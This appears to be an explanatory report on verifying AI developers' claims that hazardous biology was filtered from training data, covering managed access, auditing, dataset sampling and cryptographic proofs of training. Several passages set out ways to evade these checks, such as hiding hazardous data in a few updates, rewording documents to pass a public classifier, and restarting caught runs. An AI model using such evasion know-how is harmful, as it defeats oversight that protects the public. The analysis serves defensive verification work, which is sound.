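The filter very likely caused the lower biology scores, because the models were otherwise trained the same way. The team also checked whether the filtered models scored lower only because they were less used to multiple-choice questions. They gave the unfiltered model and a filtered one extra practice with harmless questions, and both improved by about 2 percentage points, so the gap remained.

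The unfiltered model scored only 43 per cent on the multiple-choice biology test. Without that model for comparison, someone could easily have blamed the weakly filtered model's score of 34 per cent on its small size.

The team then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers about the missing biology. After 10,000 steps, the filtered models scored higher than before but still below the original unfiltered model. The circuit-broken models, whose knowledge the team had suppressed after training, soon recovered it. How fast a model learns a subject is therefore a clue to whether its developer filtered that subject out, but a tester can't be sure what counts as slow without an unfiltered version for comparison.

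How much the filter removed depended heavily on the threshold. For one model, the team applied the classifier throughout training with a much higher threshold, which removed only 0.94 per cent of the pre-training documents. The strong filter removed about nine times as many, yet a developer could truthfully say both models were trained on filtered data.

Outsiders can check most of O'Brien and colleagues' work on filtering pre-training data. According to the page for the baseline model, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, from EleutherAI, the non-profit group that led the study, the release includes 18 models. It also includes checkpoints, the code for filtering and testing, and both original unfiltered datasets. The team withheld its filtered pre-training dataset "in an abundance of caution", but someone who ran the published code on the published data could probably produce something close to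 it. Withholding the dataset therefore mostly adds work. The team's own filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors.

The team could be this open partly because they chose a safe stand-in for their test and papers, knowledge that is related to biological weapons but not dangerous in itself. A developer who filtered out dangerous material could still publish the test scores of filtered and unfiltered models.

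Anthropic has since reported similar results with different methods. O'Brien finds these hard to reconcile with OpenAI's less encouraging experience, and has called for more fully public research on filtering. O'Brien (2026) now worries in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that his own study painted "a too rosy picture", because attackers can still fine-tune a filtered open-weight model on the missing material or put that material in the prompt.

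O'Brien gives a recent example of a claim that outsiders cannot check. The Chinese company Moonshot said it had filtered the training data of a new Kimi model to limit its hacking ability. The supporting results came from Moonshot's private tests, and O'Brien thought they looked weak. Another commenter expected Moonshot to publish the weights of a less capable model than the one it had been demonstrating. If so, tests of the published weights would not check the claim about the original model.

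## Access for vetted researchers and auditors

External tests can't show that a developer kept dangerous biology out of its training data, and publishing the data may be dangerous. Managed access is a compromise that lets a few vetted people see the material under conditions. Researchers want access so they can use the data or code in their own work, while auditors want it so they can check the developer's claims.

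### A request for Microsoft's protein-screening data

*Science* accepted managed access for a Microsoft-led study published on 2 October 2025. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to catch orders for dangerous sequences, such as the gene for a toxin. The researchers used AI design tools to generate altered versions of dangerous proteins and sent the sequences to the developers of four screening programs. The programs failed to flag hundreds of them. After the developers patched the programs, each missed only a few per cent, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). The researchers never made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic.

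The team kept the work confidential until the patches were in wide use. But the altered sequences and the software that produced them could still help someone look for gaps in the patched programs. The team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts about what to publish. Some wanted full transparency and others restraint, as Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, recounts in the company's *When AI Meets Biology*. *Science* rejected the first version of the paper because its description was too vague for others to reproduce the work, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). The team then placed the sensitive data and code with a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS).

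Suppose a university scientist has written a new screening program and wants to test it on the altered sequences. Her request would go through these steps:

1. She decides which materials she needs. The team sorted them into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to critical software. She probably needs the sequences but not the software that generated them.
2. She applies to IBBIS, stating her identity, her institution and what she intends to do.
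3. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether she is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research.
4. If the committee approves, she signs an agreement written for her case, which includes a promise not to disclose the material. Only then does IBBIS send her the data.

IBBIS can declassify material if the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation would take over the scheme if IBBIS had to close. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and staff indefinitely.

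The scheme lets an approved scientist repeat the study, which would be impossible if Microsoft had kept everything secret. Everyone else has to rely on what she reports. If she finds a mistake, the agreement she signed determines how much of the evidence she can publish.

There is some evidence that the researchers found the scheme workable. In July 2026, much of the same team published a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), and again made the sensitive data available only through IBBIS. But they are largely the people who set up the scheme. Neither Microsoft nor Wittmann and colleagues report how many people have applied, how many the committee refused or how long applicants waited. Those figures would be much better evidence of whether outside scientists can get the material.

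AIChE describes IBBIS as a neutral third party. IBBIS is more independent than a committee inside Microsoft would be, and an endowment makes it less dependent on the company than yearly payments would. But Microsoft provided the endowment, and an IBBIS employee co-wrote the follow-up study. An applicant trying to show that the research was wrong might reasonably prefer a committee without those ties.

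Deciding when to declassify the material could also be difficult, and Microsoft does not explain how anyone would judge that the risk had subsided enough. In the follow-up, two of the four patched programs did well on a harder test without further changes, and the other two improved after updates. This suggests that the old sequences are becoming less useful to an attacker. But Wittmann and colleagues warn that better design tools could make the existing programs ineffective.

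### Proposals for biological data and AI tools

Microsoft's team designed its scheme for one study, but two proposals from early 2026 would apply managed access much more widely. Bloomfield and colleagues would control newly created data with their Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which rank data by what an AI model could learn from them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, would set access according to how dangerous a finished AI tool is.

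| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main controls proposed |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | anything else, which covers the vast majority of biological data | none required |
| BDL-1 | general patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | managed access, with records of use and limits on bulk downloading |
| BDL-2 | how viruses spread among animals or cross between species | accredited identity, hardware keys, hidden marks for tracing leaks |
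| BDL-3 | what makes viruses dangerous to people | approval of each use, work inside a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | what makes a virus more dangerous than its known natural forms | screening in advance and the strictest monitoring |

For the two highest levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that keeps the data inside. They would submit their own programs and could take out only results that a reviewer has checked. OpenSAFELY in England already does this with health records. Training a large AI model this way would be harder, because the system would need far more computing power and the researchers could not remove the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data.

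Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest tracing leaks by hiding a different mark in each recipient's copy, or by adding fake records that no honest researcher would need and that raise an alarm when someone opens them. They acknowledge that marks may not survive editing and that a researcher might use a fake record by accident.

The NTI framework in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) has four risk levels. The checks on a user depend on the risk level and on whether the developer hands over the whole tool or offers it through an interface.

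| Risk level of the tool | Who may have the code, data and weights | Who may use it through an interface |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | everyone | everyone |
| 2, low | identifiable, legitimate users | everyone |
| 3, medium | legitimate users with a reason to need it | identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | legitimate users with a reason to need it |

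Above level 1, the requirements for using a tool through an interface are one step lower than those for getting the full tool, because the developer can monitor use and keep safeguards in place. At level 2, someone requesting the full tool might only need to confirm an institutional email address. At level 3, the developer might also hold a video call and look for scientific publications. At level 4, it might ask for grant documents and contact someone else at the institution who knows about the project.

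According to the framework, withholding a tool's weights alone protects it only if training an equivalent one is too expensive for most people. If the training data are not public, the developer can instead control the tool by managing access to the data. One person Carter and Butchello interviewed described biological AI tools as a condensed form of their training data.

The two proposals complement each other because data controls make it harder to train a dangerous tool, while tool controls limit who can use one that already exists. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that good data controls could make open models safer to release, because an attacker would have trouble finding the missing data. This would apply to models such as ESM3 and Evo 2, whose training data excluded many viruses.

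Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity specialist, thinks data controls are worth having because most of the data for future biological models do not exist yet. Such controls can do little about virus data that are already public, and Yassif adds that trying to remove existing data from the internet could harm public health work.

### Delay, fairness and who decides

Approving users could slow urgent research. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and Bloomfield and colleagues report complaints that some decisions seem arbitrary or intended to block unpopular research. They would therefore guarantee every applicant a decision by a set deadline and a right to appeal to an independent body. They would also lift restrictions on data about a virus that is causing a serious outbreak.

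That exception might come too late. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic who generally supports the proposal, considers how it would have worked in early 2020. Scientists published the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attaches to human cells, and vaccine developers were using the results before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Some of these studies would probably have counted as BDL-3 or BDL-4, so an expert panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was.

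The delay would probably have been smaller for the genome, which would have fallen under BDL-1 or higher. GISAID, a widely used database of virus genomes, already requires users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms, much like the lightest of the proposed controls. The laboratory studies would have faced the stricter controls. Automatically suspending restrictions for any new human virus until a panel decided otherwise would avoid the delay, but it would also release the most sensitive data when attackers might most want them.

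Checks on users can also exclude honest scientists. Carter and Butchello point out that the usual signs of legitimacy favour people at established, wealthy institutions over others, especially those in poorer countries. Some of their interviewees wanted a person to review unusual cases, not just an automatic check. Others suggested that foreign scientists might not trust a system run by the US government, or that applicants might fear losing funding if they revealed their research interests. Access through an interface could be fairer in one respect, because people could use a tool without owning the computers to run it.

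Managed access also takes time and money that small laboratories may not have. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by the same University of Virginia academic, adds that universities reward scientists for publishing open code and weights but would rarely give credit for a managed release. An academic who follows the NTI framework could do more work for less recognition. Carter and Butchello suggest that funders pay for shared platforms, which would at least save each laboratory from running its own.

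The two proposals differ over who should decide. Carter and Butchello leave most decisions to developers and the platforms that host their tools. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board whose rules would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting them, a committee would review the classification, and the board would handle the most worrying cases itself. Until such a body exists, developers have to guess. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal for the board, wrote that there is "no expert-backed guidance on which data poses meaningful risks", Euronews (2026) reported.

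Some scientists doubt that data controls would prevent much harm. *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, a review of such safeguards, reports an argument that biological design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. If that is right, restricting pathogen data would slow honest research without weakening the most worrying models. ESM3 and Evo 2 both did poorly on viruses, which counts against the strongest version of this argument, but their results don't show what models trained on other kinds of data could learn.

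Governments could also get around the controls. A RAND report, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, concludes that controls on information and materials might stop individuals with few resources but not technically advanced groups such as states. A state could probably produce the data in its own laboratories. The main reasons for managed access are therefore to stop less capable attackers and to keep a record of who received the data.

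Supporters also argue that managed access can lead to more sharing. Judd (2026), in a proposal for a US government system, writes that it "makes opening data safe". Managed access could plausibly increase sharing of material that an organisation would otherwise keep entirely secret, as Microsoft's team might have done with its sequences. For data that scientists would otherwise publish, it restricts sharing. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a version of the BDL proposal published in *Science*, therefore recommends applying it narrowly and reviewing it regularly.

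### What auditors gain from deeper access

A company that trains a chatbot could use the same methods to let auditors examine its data. How much they could confirm would depend on what the company let them see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the main argument for giving them more access. With black-box access, auditors can only send questions to a model and read the answers. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal calculations. The paper argues for white-box access and for access to material outside the model, such as training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results.

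The reasons for giving auditors more access are clearest with a specific claim, such as "We filtered hazardous biology out of the pre-training data." An auditor who can only ask the model questions can't easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is refusing to answer. An auditor with the weights can fine-tune the model to stop refusing, but the weights still don't show exactly what the developer removed.

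The auditor can answer much of that question by running the filtering code on documents of known content and counting how many hazardous ones it misses and how many harmless ones it removes. The auditor also needs the filtered data and the records of the filtering job, because the code alone doesn't prove that the developer ran it on the full dataset or with the same settings.

Auditors may also need to talk to the people who did the work. An engineer might explain that the team lowered the filter's threshold late in the project, or that someone added a collection of scientific papers after filtering. Such facts may not appear in the final code. People can mislead an auditor or forget, so the auditor has to check their accounts against dated records.

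Deeper access also creates risks, since an auditor could leak the weights or misuse hazardous data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) therefore treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and asks when more is necessary. It argues for starting there because black-box queries are easy to repeat, reveal little about the model's design and test the system's actual behaviour.

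This is a good reason to begin with questions when the claim is about behaviour, but a weaker one when it is about training data. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to report what access they had, so that readers can judge how much weight to give a favourable finding. If an auditor who used only an interface reports "no evidence of hazardous training data", the finding is very weak evidence about the data.

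### What auditors can see at present

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers to inspect general-purpose AI models. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand technical documents from a developer and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is obeying the law. These documents include a non-public account of how the developer selected and filtered its data. The Commission can therefore learn more about a filter than the public can, but it may still have only the developer's description.

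Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model if the documents are not enough, or to investigate a serious risk to the EU as a whole. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. The article does not explicitly mention training data. The Commission might obtain data under its broader power to demand information, but a developer could dispute whether it needed a full copy. A request would also have to concern the developer's duties under the Act, and training a model on legally published virology does not in itself violate the Act.

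Some developers let outsiders see more than the law requires. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report without the redactions in the public version. SecureBio called its review the first of its kind, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*. A reviewer who compares both versions can say whether the company has hidden something important. But the unredacted report is still the company's own account, and reading it does not let the reviewer inspect the training data.

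In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. This could make claims about data much easier to check, because someone who is present during training can see which files the training program reads. But the promise doesn't mean that evaluators may open those files. If their agreement covers only the model and its safety tests, they can report on the model's behaviour but can't confirm how the company filtered its data.

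### Searching a dataset for hazardous documents

Suppose an auditor does get access to a filtered dataset of one billion documents. Nobody can read all of it, but the auditor can read a random sample and calculate how many hazardous documents might remain. If a fraction *p* of the documents is hazardous, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* documents is:

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

The auditor wants to know how large *p* could be before an empty sample became surprising, which by convention means that it would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3 divided by *n*. If the auditor reads 100,000 documents and finds nothing hazardous, the upper limit is therefore about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a dataset of a billion documents could still contain up to about 30,000 hazardous ones.

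| Random documents read, none hazardous | Upper limit on the hazardous share | Hazardous documents still possible in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |

At one minute per document, one person would need about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work, to read 100,000 documents, and about 300 years to read 30 million. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every hazardous document. If the auditor recognises only 80 per cent, the limit for a sample of 100,000 rises from 30,000 to 37,500.

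There may be no hazardous documents in the data, since 30,000 is only an upper limit, but that number is large enough to matter. In the *Deep Ignorance* study, fine-tuning on 24,453 papers restored some of the knowledge that filtering had kept out of the models. The same papers scattered among a billion other documents would probably have a weaker effect, because fine-tuning concentrates a model's training on them.

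A targeted search makes better use of the auditor's time. The auditor could search for the titles of known hazardous papers, for specialist terms, and for documents similar in meaning to known examples. Suppose this search finds 2 million documents out of the billion, and the auditor reads 10,000 of them at random and finds nothing hazardous. The upper limit for that group is then 3 in 10,000, or 600 hazardous documents. The auditor has done a tenth of the reading and learned much more about the documents most likely to be hazardous.

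The other 998 million documents might still include hazardous texts that the search missed because they use unusual words, are in another language, or come from badly scanned pages. If the auditor reads 90,000 random documents from this group and again finds nothing, the upper limit on hazardous documents there is still about 33,000. A targeted search is therefore a better way to catch a careless or dishonest developer, but it can't prove by itself that the rest of the dataset is clean.

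The auditor can test the search on documents whose content is already known, for instance by adding 200 texts on the relevant subject to a copy of the dataset and counting how many the search finds. If it finds 190, it probably misses around 5 per cent of similar texts. The test is a less reliable measure of how well the search finds texts that differ from the 200, such as those that someone has disguised.

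None of this helps if the developer hands over a dataset other than the one it trained on. Even an honest developer could accidentally supply an early version or forget a dataset that a different team used for fine-tuning.

Auditors can make such a substitution harder by asking for every dataset from every stage of training and comparing the total number of tokens with the training logs. They can also copy the data from the storage system that the training program used and check the file dates, or rerun a short part of the training from a saved checkpoint. Each check gives a dishonest developer another record to falsify, but the developer usually controls all of these records. If the developer made a cryptographic commitment to the dataset before training, the auditor could at least detect later changes.

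### Independence and what auditors may publish

An auditor who depends on the developer has reasons to be lenient, since the developer may choose the auditor, pay the fee and decide whether to hire the same firm again. Bloomfield and colleagues raise a similar concern about the NIH, which has overseen research that it also funds. They want oversight by a neutral body that is neither hostile to scientists nor made up of their funders. For an AI audit, a regulator could choose the auditor from an approved list and pay with money collected from all developers. That would make the auditor less financially dependent on the developer, but few people may understand both virology and large-scale AI training, and some of them may hope to work for the companies they inspect.

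An auditor may also withhold criticism for fear of losing access. A contract could reduce this pressure by fixing the period of access in advance and letting the auditor tell the public if the developer ends it early.

Auditors also need some freedom to publish. A developer with a real safety reason for withholding its data can't let them publish hazardous documents or a precise guide to what the filter missed. But the results of a trusted research environment show how much can safely leave a secure system. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest limiting the output to totals, statistics and text that a reviewer has checked. An auditor could publish the number of documents searched, the number of hazardous ones found and the filter's error rate without identifying any document.

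Whoever checks an auditor's report for dangerous details should not be able to remove embarrassing ones. A developer doing this check could delete a high error rate and call the deletion a security measure. A separate reviewer with biosecurity expertise could instead decide which details are dangerous, and the published version could mark and explain each removal. The auditor should also be free to list the datasets that the developer refused to show, since names such as "fine-tuning data, third stage" would barely help an attacker.

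## Proving how a model was trained without showing the data

An auditor who has searched a dataset and found nothing hazardous still can't be sure that the developer trained its model on that dataset. Computer scientists have proposed several ways to show which data a model was trained on without making the data public. The simplest methods need little computation but prove little, while the most rigorous still need too much computation to be practical for a large training run.

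### Commitments

Nearly all of these methods start with a commitment, in which the developer publishes a short string of characters computed from its dataset before training. A hash function can compute such a string from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same string, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. The developer therefore can't later pass off another dataset as the original. If outsiders might guess the file's content, the developer adds a secret random value before hashing so that outsiders can't confirm a guess.

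If the developer computes one hash for the whole dataset, it has to show all the data to prove anything about it. A Merkle tree avoids this. The developer hashes each document separately, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the process until a single hash, the root, remains. To prove that a document belongs to the dataset, the developer gives the auditor the document and one neighbouring hash from each level, and the auditor recomputes the root. A tree for a billion documents has about 30 levels, so the proof needs only about 30 short hashes besides the document.

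The tree also fixes the position of each document. After the developer publishes the root, an auditor can ask for any document by number, such as document 48,213,007. Because the auditor chooses which documents to check, it no longer has to trust the developer to choose a random sample.

A commitment still doesn't show that the developer trained on the committed data.

### Replaying selected steps

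Training is a long series of updates, and an auditor can check one of them without repeating the rest. In each update, the program calculates new weights from the current weights, a batch of examples and the optimiser state (mostly running averages that affect how far each weight moves). Anyone with the same inputs and code can repeat the calculation and compare the results.

Hengrui Jia and colleagues built on this in 2021 with a method called proof-of-learning. The developer saves the model's weights at intervals during training, along with a record of the data, and a verifier reruns selected stretches of the training. According to Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* (2026), the main drawback is the amount of weight data the developer has to save and transfer. At two bytes per weight, one copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, so 1,000 copies would need 810 terabytes.

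Rounding differences also keep a replayed training run from matching the original exactly, and a verifier who allows for them gives a dishonest developer some room to cheat. *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism* describes a way to control the rounding so that an auditor with different hardware can repeat the training and expect to get the same weights. If the results differ, the auditor and developer compare hashes of their weights from the middle of the run, then from the middle of the half where the disagreement began, and so on. About 20 comparisons are enough to find the first disputed update in a run of a million. But the auditor has to repeat the whole run to discover a dispute.

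A developer might also design its records to pass a replay. For example, it could look for harmless text that moves the weights in almost the same direction as the hazardous text it really used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting such data and code as an unsolved problem.

In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a test that needs less computation. For a short time after training on a batch of text, a language model predicts that text unusually well. A checkpoint saved soon after a batch should therefore predict it better than an earlier checkpoint does, and a verifier can use this to check that the developer used the declared text in roughly the declared order. The test is related to membership inference, but here the verifier has the advantage of checkpoints from the middle of training.

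Its weakness is that the declared text can leave these traces even if the developer also trained on other text. In Liu and Sharma's tests, the method did not reliably detect text that a trainer had secretly added. This seriously limits its use for checking a filtering claim, where the concern is that the model learned from something the developer did not declare.

### How Training Witnesses works

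Liu and Sharma's system, described in September 2026, is meant to catch additions too. A separate program runs alongside the training, records every update, and immediately replays a random few. The weights are still in the computer's memory at that point, so the developer doesn't have to store a copy of them for every update.

The record begins with hashes of the starting weights, the starting optimiser state and the program that performs an update. For each update, the system then does the following:

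1. It writes down a fingerprint of the weights, a fingerprint of the optimiser state, and hashes of the batch of data.
2. The training program performs the update, and the system writes down fingerprints of the result.
3. The system calculates a random-looking number from what it has just recorded. This number determines whether it will check the update, so the trainer has to commit to the result before knowing whether a check will follow.
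4. If the number selects the update, the system runs the declared program again on the declared data and compares the outcome. It also copies one randomly chosen weight into the record.
5. It signs the entry with a key that it uses only once. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry would break the chain.

The system also records a commitment to each checkpoint the developer saves for release, so anyone who downloads the weights can confirm that they came from this training run.

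The fingerprint of the weights has to be quick to calculate because the system needs one before and after every update. The system multiplies each row of weights by a fixed set of random vectors, which reduces the row to a few numbers. Suppose a row has 1,000 weights and its fingerprint has 10 numbers. Many different rows share the same fingerprint, so someone cheating could look for a change that leaves it unchanged. Liu and Sharma prove that any such change must alter at least 11 of the 1,000 weights, and the more weights it alters, the more likely the check on a randomly chosen weight is to find it.

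The system hashes the data in two ways. One hash fixes the exact content of the batch. The others cover every run of consecutive tokens of a set length. If the length is 50, the system hashes tokens 1 to 50, then 2 to 51, and so on. Someone who has a text can calculate its hashes and look for them in the record, and will find a match even if the developer used only a passage of it. A paraphrase or translation would not match.

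### Test results

Liu and Sharma secretly replaced, added or removed training text and measured how often the system detected the changes when it checked 1 per cent of updates. It almost always detected changes at least as large as those that earlier research had found sufficient to plant harmful behaviour in a model. The detection rates closely matched the theory. They also took a finished model with 100 million parameters and tried to change its behaviour without changing its fingerprint. Every altered model they reported had a detectably different fingerprint.

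Liu and Sharma measured how much time and memory the system added when training models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters. Training the largest, on two processors, took at most 1.19 times as long as usual and needed at most 1.11 times as much memory. If the same time ratio held for Ai2's largest OLMo 3 model, which would cost roughly $2.75 million to train at rental prices, keeping the record would add about $520,000. That is much cheaper than training the model again, but the ratio may not hold, because the timings came from runs of about 100 million tokens and Llama 3.1 405B has about 200 times as many parameters as the largest model they tested.

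### What the record certifies

The guarantees depend on what the verifier can see. In "open training", the verifier has the model and its training data, and Liu and Sharma say the system protects against a trainer who uses undeclared data and against one who falsely claims to have left a text out. With "open weights", they claim protection only against undeclared data, such as test questions that a developer has secretly added to the training data.

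A developer who withholds its training data for safety is at best in the same position as the developer of an open-weights model. The record would then work much like a membership query. An auditor could presumably check whether the training data include a virology paper they already have, but would not learn what else the data contain.

The developer can also keep its training code secret, because the verifier can check whether the same update program was used throughout from the program's hash alone. Liu and Sharma require a limit on the program's size, since a developer could otherwise hide a large amount of data in the code.

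The guarantees also depend on the model's starting point. The verifier receives the initial weights and optimiser state, and Liu and Sharma assume that a trainer can't hide much undeclared information in them without the verifier noticing. This is reasonable if training starts from random numbers that the verifier can regenerate, but much less so for fine-tuning, because the starting weights could come from a model that has already learned dangerous biology. The developer would then also need a record of the earlier training, back to the random numbers.

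The recording program runs on the developer's own computers. The version that Liu and Sharma tested hides its secret keys in deliberately scrambled code, which they also assume the developer cannot extract, copy or alter. Their mathematical proofs instead assume a stronger method that would let outsiders verify the program's work cryptographically. The tested version therefore has low overhead but lacks the strongest guarantee, which applies only to the version in the proofs.

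Liu and Sharma asked an AI agent, Kimi K3, to forge a record, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. They acknowledge they did not commission a full professional security audit. A large AI developer could put skilled engineers on the same problem for months.

### How many false updates would escape

Suppose the system checks each update with a probability of 1 per cent, independently of the others, and every check of a false update exposes it. One false update then escapes with probability 0.99. The chance that all of *k* false updates escape is:

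*0.99ᵏ*

| False updates | Chance that all escape |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 300 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 0.007 |

A developer who cheats throughout training will almost certainly be caught, but one who cheats briefly probably won't. Liu and Sharma spread the false data evenly over the training run in their tests, but someone trying to avoid detection could put it all in a few large updates.

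As a rough illustration of the risk, a developer could hide the 24,453 biology papers from the *Deep Ignorance* study in 49 false updates, assuming 8,000 tokens per paper and 4 million per update. If the system checks 1 per cent of updates, it would miss all 49 about 61 per cent of the time. Checking 10 per cent reduces that chance to 0.6 per cent, but making the record then takes more resources. The model might not learn much from one pass through the papers, and each further pass would require another 49 false updates.

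The figures in the table are also a best case, because a check might miss a false update. A trainer might find a change to the weights that leaves both their fingerprint and the optimiser state correct. A replay would then expose the change only if the one weight it samples is among those altered. If the change affects a tenth of the weights, the chance of catching it falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 per update, and 300 such updates would all escape with probability 0.74. Liu and Sharma's proven bound is weaker still, because it allows for changes to far fewer weights. However, their experiments suggest that a change small enough to escape the fingerprint has very little effect on what the model does.

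The calculation also assumes that the developer gets only one attempt. A developer that could abandon a run whenever a check exposed it, then secretly start again, would eventually pass by chance. The verifier therefore has to register each attempt in advance and count an abandoned run as a failure.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it did a computation correctly without revealing the inputs. In a typical method, the developer turns the computation into a very long list of equations that connect each intermediate number to earlier ones, and commits to all the numbers. The auditor then sends random challenges. If any equation is false, the developer has almost no chance of answering every challenge correctly, and the answers reveal nothing else about the numbers.

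*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines the aim of a proof of training as showing that a developer trained a model correctly on a dataset to which it has committed. The auditor would not need the data or the weights. The auditor also would not have to trust a recording program on the developer's computers, because a false proof would fail whatever software had produced it.

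The obstacle is the amount of computation required. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model because it takes far longer, often involves randomness, and has to carry results from one step to the next. *zkDL* (2023) describes its method as the first zero-knowledge proof for deep-learning training. Liu and Sharma report that this method takes just under a second per update for a network of 10 million parameters.

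*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes a later system that takes about 15 minutes to prove each training update of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that speed, proving 100,000 updates one after another would take almost three years, and VGG-11 is far smaller than current language models.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) argues that fine-tuning is a more realistic place to start, because some methods train only a small set of added weights and leave the original model unchanged. VeriLoRA, a system for this kind of fine-tuning, can prove a single step for a model with 13 billion parameters in about 250 seconds. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes proofs that also enforce rules about the data while keeping the examples hidden. The proof fails if a developer uses an example that the rules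 do not allow or exceeds a quota for one kind of data.

Proving something about the finished model, rather than about its training, takes much less computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method in which the developer first commits to the weights. The auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, regardless of how long they had been trained. The proof shows only how the model performs on the chosen text. It supports a behaviour claim but not a process claim, because a developer could pass it with a model trained on any data.

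Zero-knowledge proofs don't necessarily keep training code secret. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that in the usual designs the verifier knows the training procedure, because it is built into the proof or the program that checks the proof. A developer that considers its code hazardous or commercially valuable would need a different design.

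### A plan for the largest models

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang published such a design in June 2026, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. They note that Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proving a full training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000. They themselves estimate that the extra work during training would add only about 2 to 10 per cent for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

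The developer saves work by proving only small samples of the computation. Before training, it commits to the data, the starting weights and a private description of the procedure. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results from every layer of the model, while separate devices record hashes of the traffic between computers. Later, the auditor picks an update and a random sample of the numbers computed in it. The developer repeats that update and proves that the sampled numbers are correct and match the hashes. With a sample of 4,605 numbers, the auditor would almost certainly catch an error that affected at least 1 per cent of the results.

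Even a sampled proof takes a lot of computation. By the paper's estimates, one update would require about 26 trillion elementary checks, and a cluster of 1,024 processors could prove about a billion of them per second. Proving one update would therefore take roughly seven hours, so an auditor could demand proofs for only a small number. If 300 updates out of a million were false and the auditor examined 100 at random, this check would have a 97% chance of missing all the false ones. The recorded network traffic would have to provide most of the evidence about the unexamined updates.

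Nobody has built this system, and the figures are mostly estimates. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working prototype would take about 36 months, and they list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, the part of each update that calculates how to change the weights, for a full language model with the same rounding as real processors. If that is impossible, they would have to redesign the method. Many leading models use both reinforcement learning and a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the weights for each token, and the plan doesn't yet cover either.

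Under the proposal, the developer could prove that a publicly known classifier for hazardous content flags less than a stated share of the committed dataset, without showing anyone the documents. An auditor would not learn how much hazardous content the classifier missed. Because the classifier would be public, a developer could also test hazardous documents against it and reword them until they passed.

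### Signed records and protected hardware

Software companies already sign records of how they built a program, and developers could do the same for models. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes records of the datasets, code, settings and computers behind a model, each tied to a hash of the exact file it describes. It uses two existing tools, in-toto for the format and Sigstore for the signatures. A company would check these records before using a model and set aside any model without sufficient evidence.

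Signing takes little work, and it lets others detect whether someone has replaced the model or changed its record. But a developer can also sign a false statement. Tan and his co-authors are mainly concerned with outside attackers who tamper with models, and their short paper proposes tests of the idea but reports no results. For an auditor, a signature is useful mostly because the developer can't later deny having made the statement.

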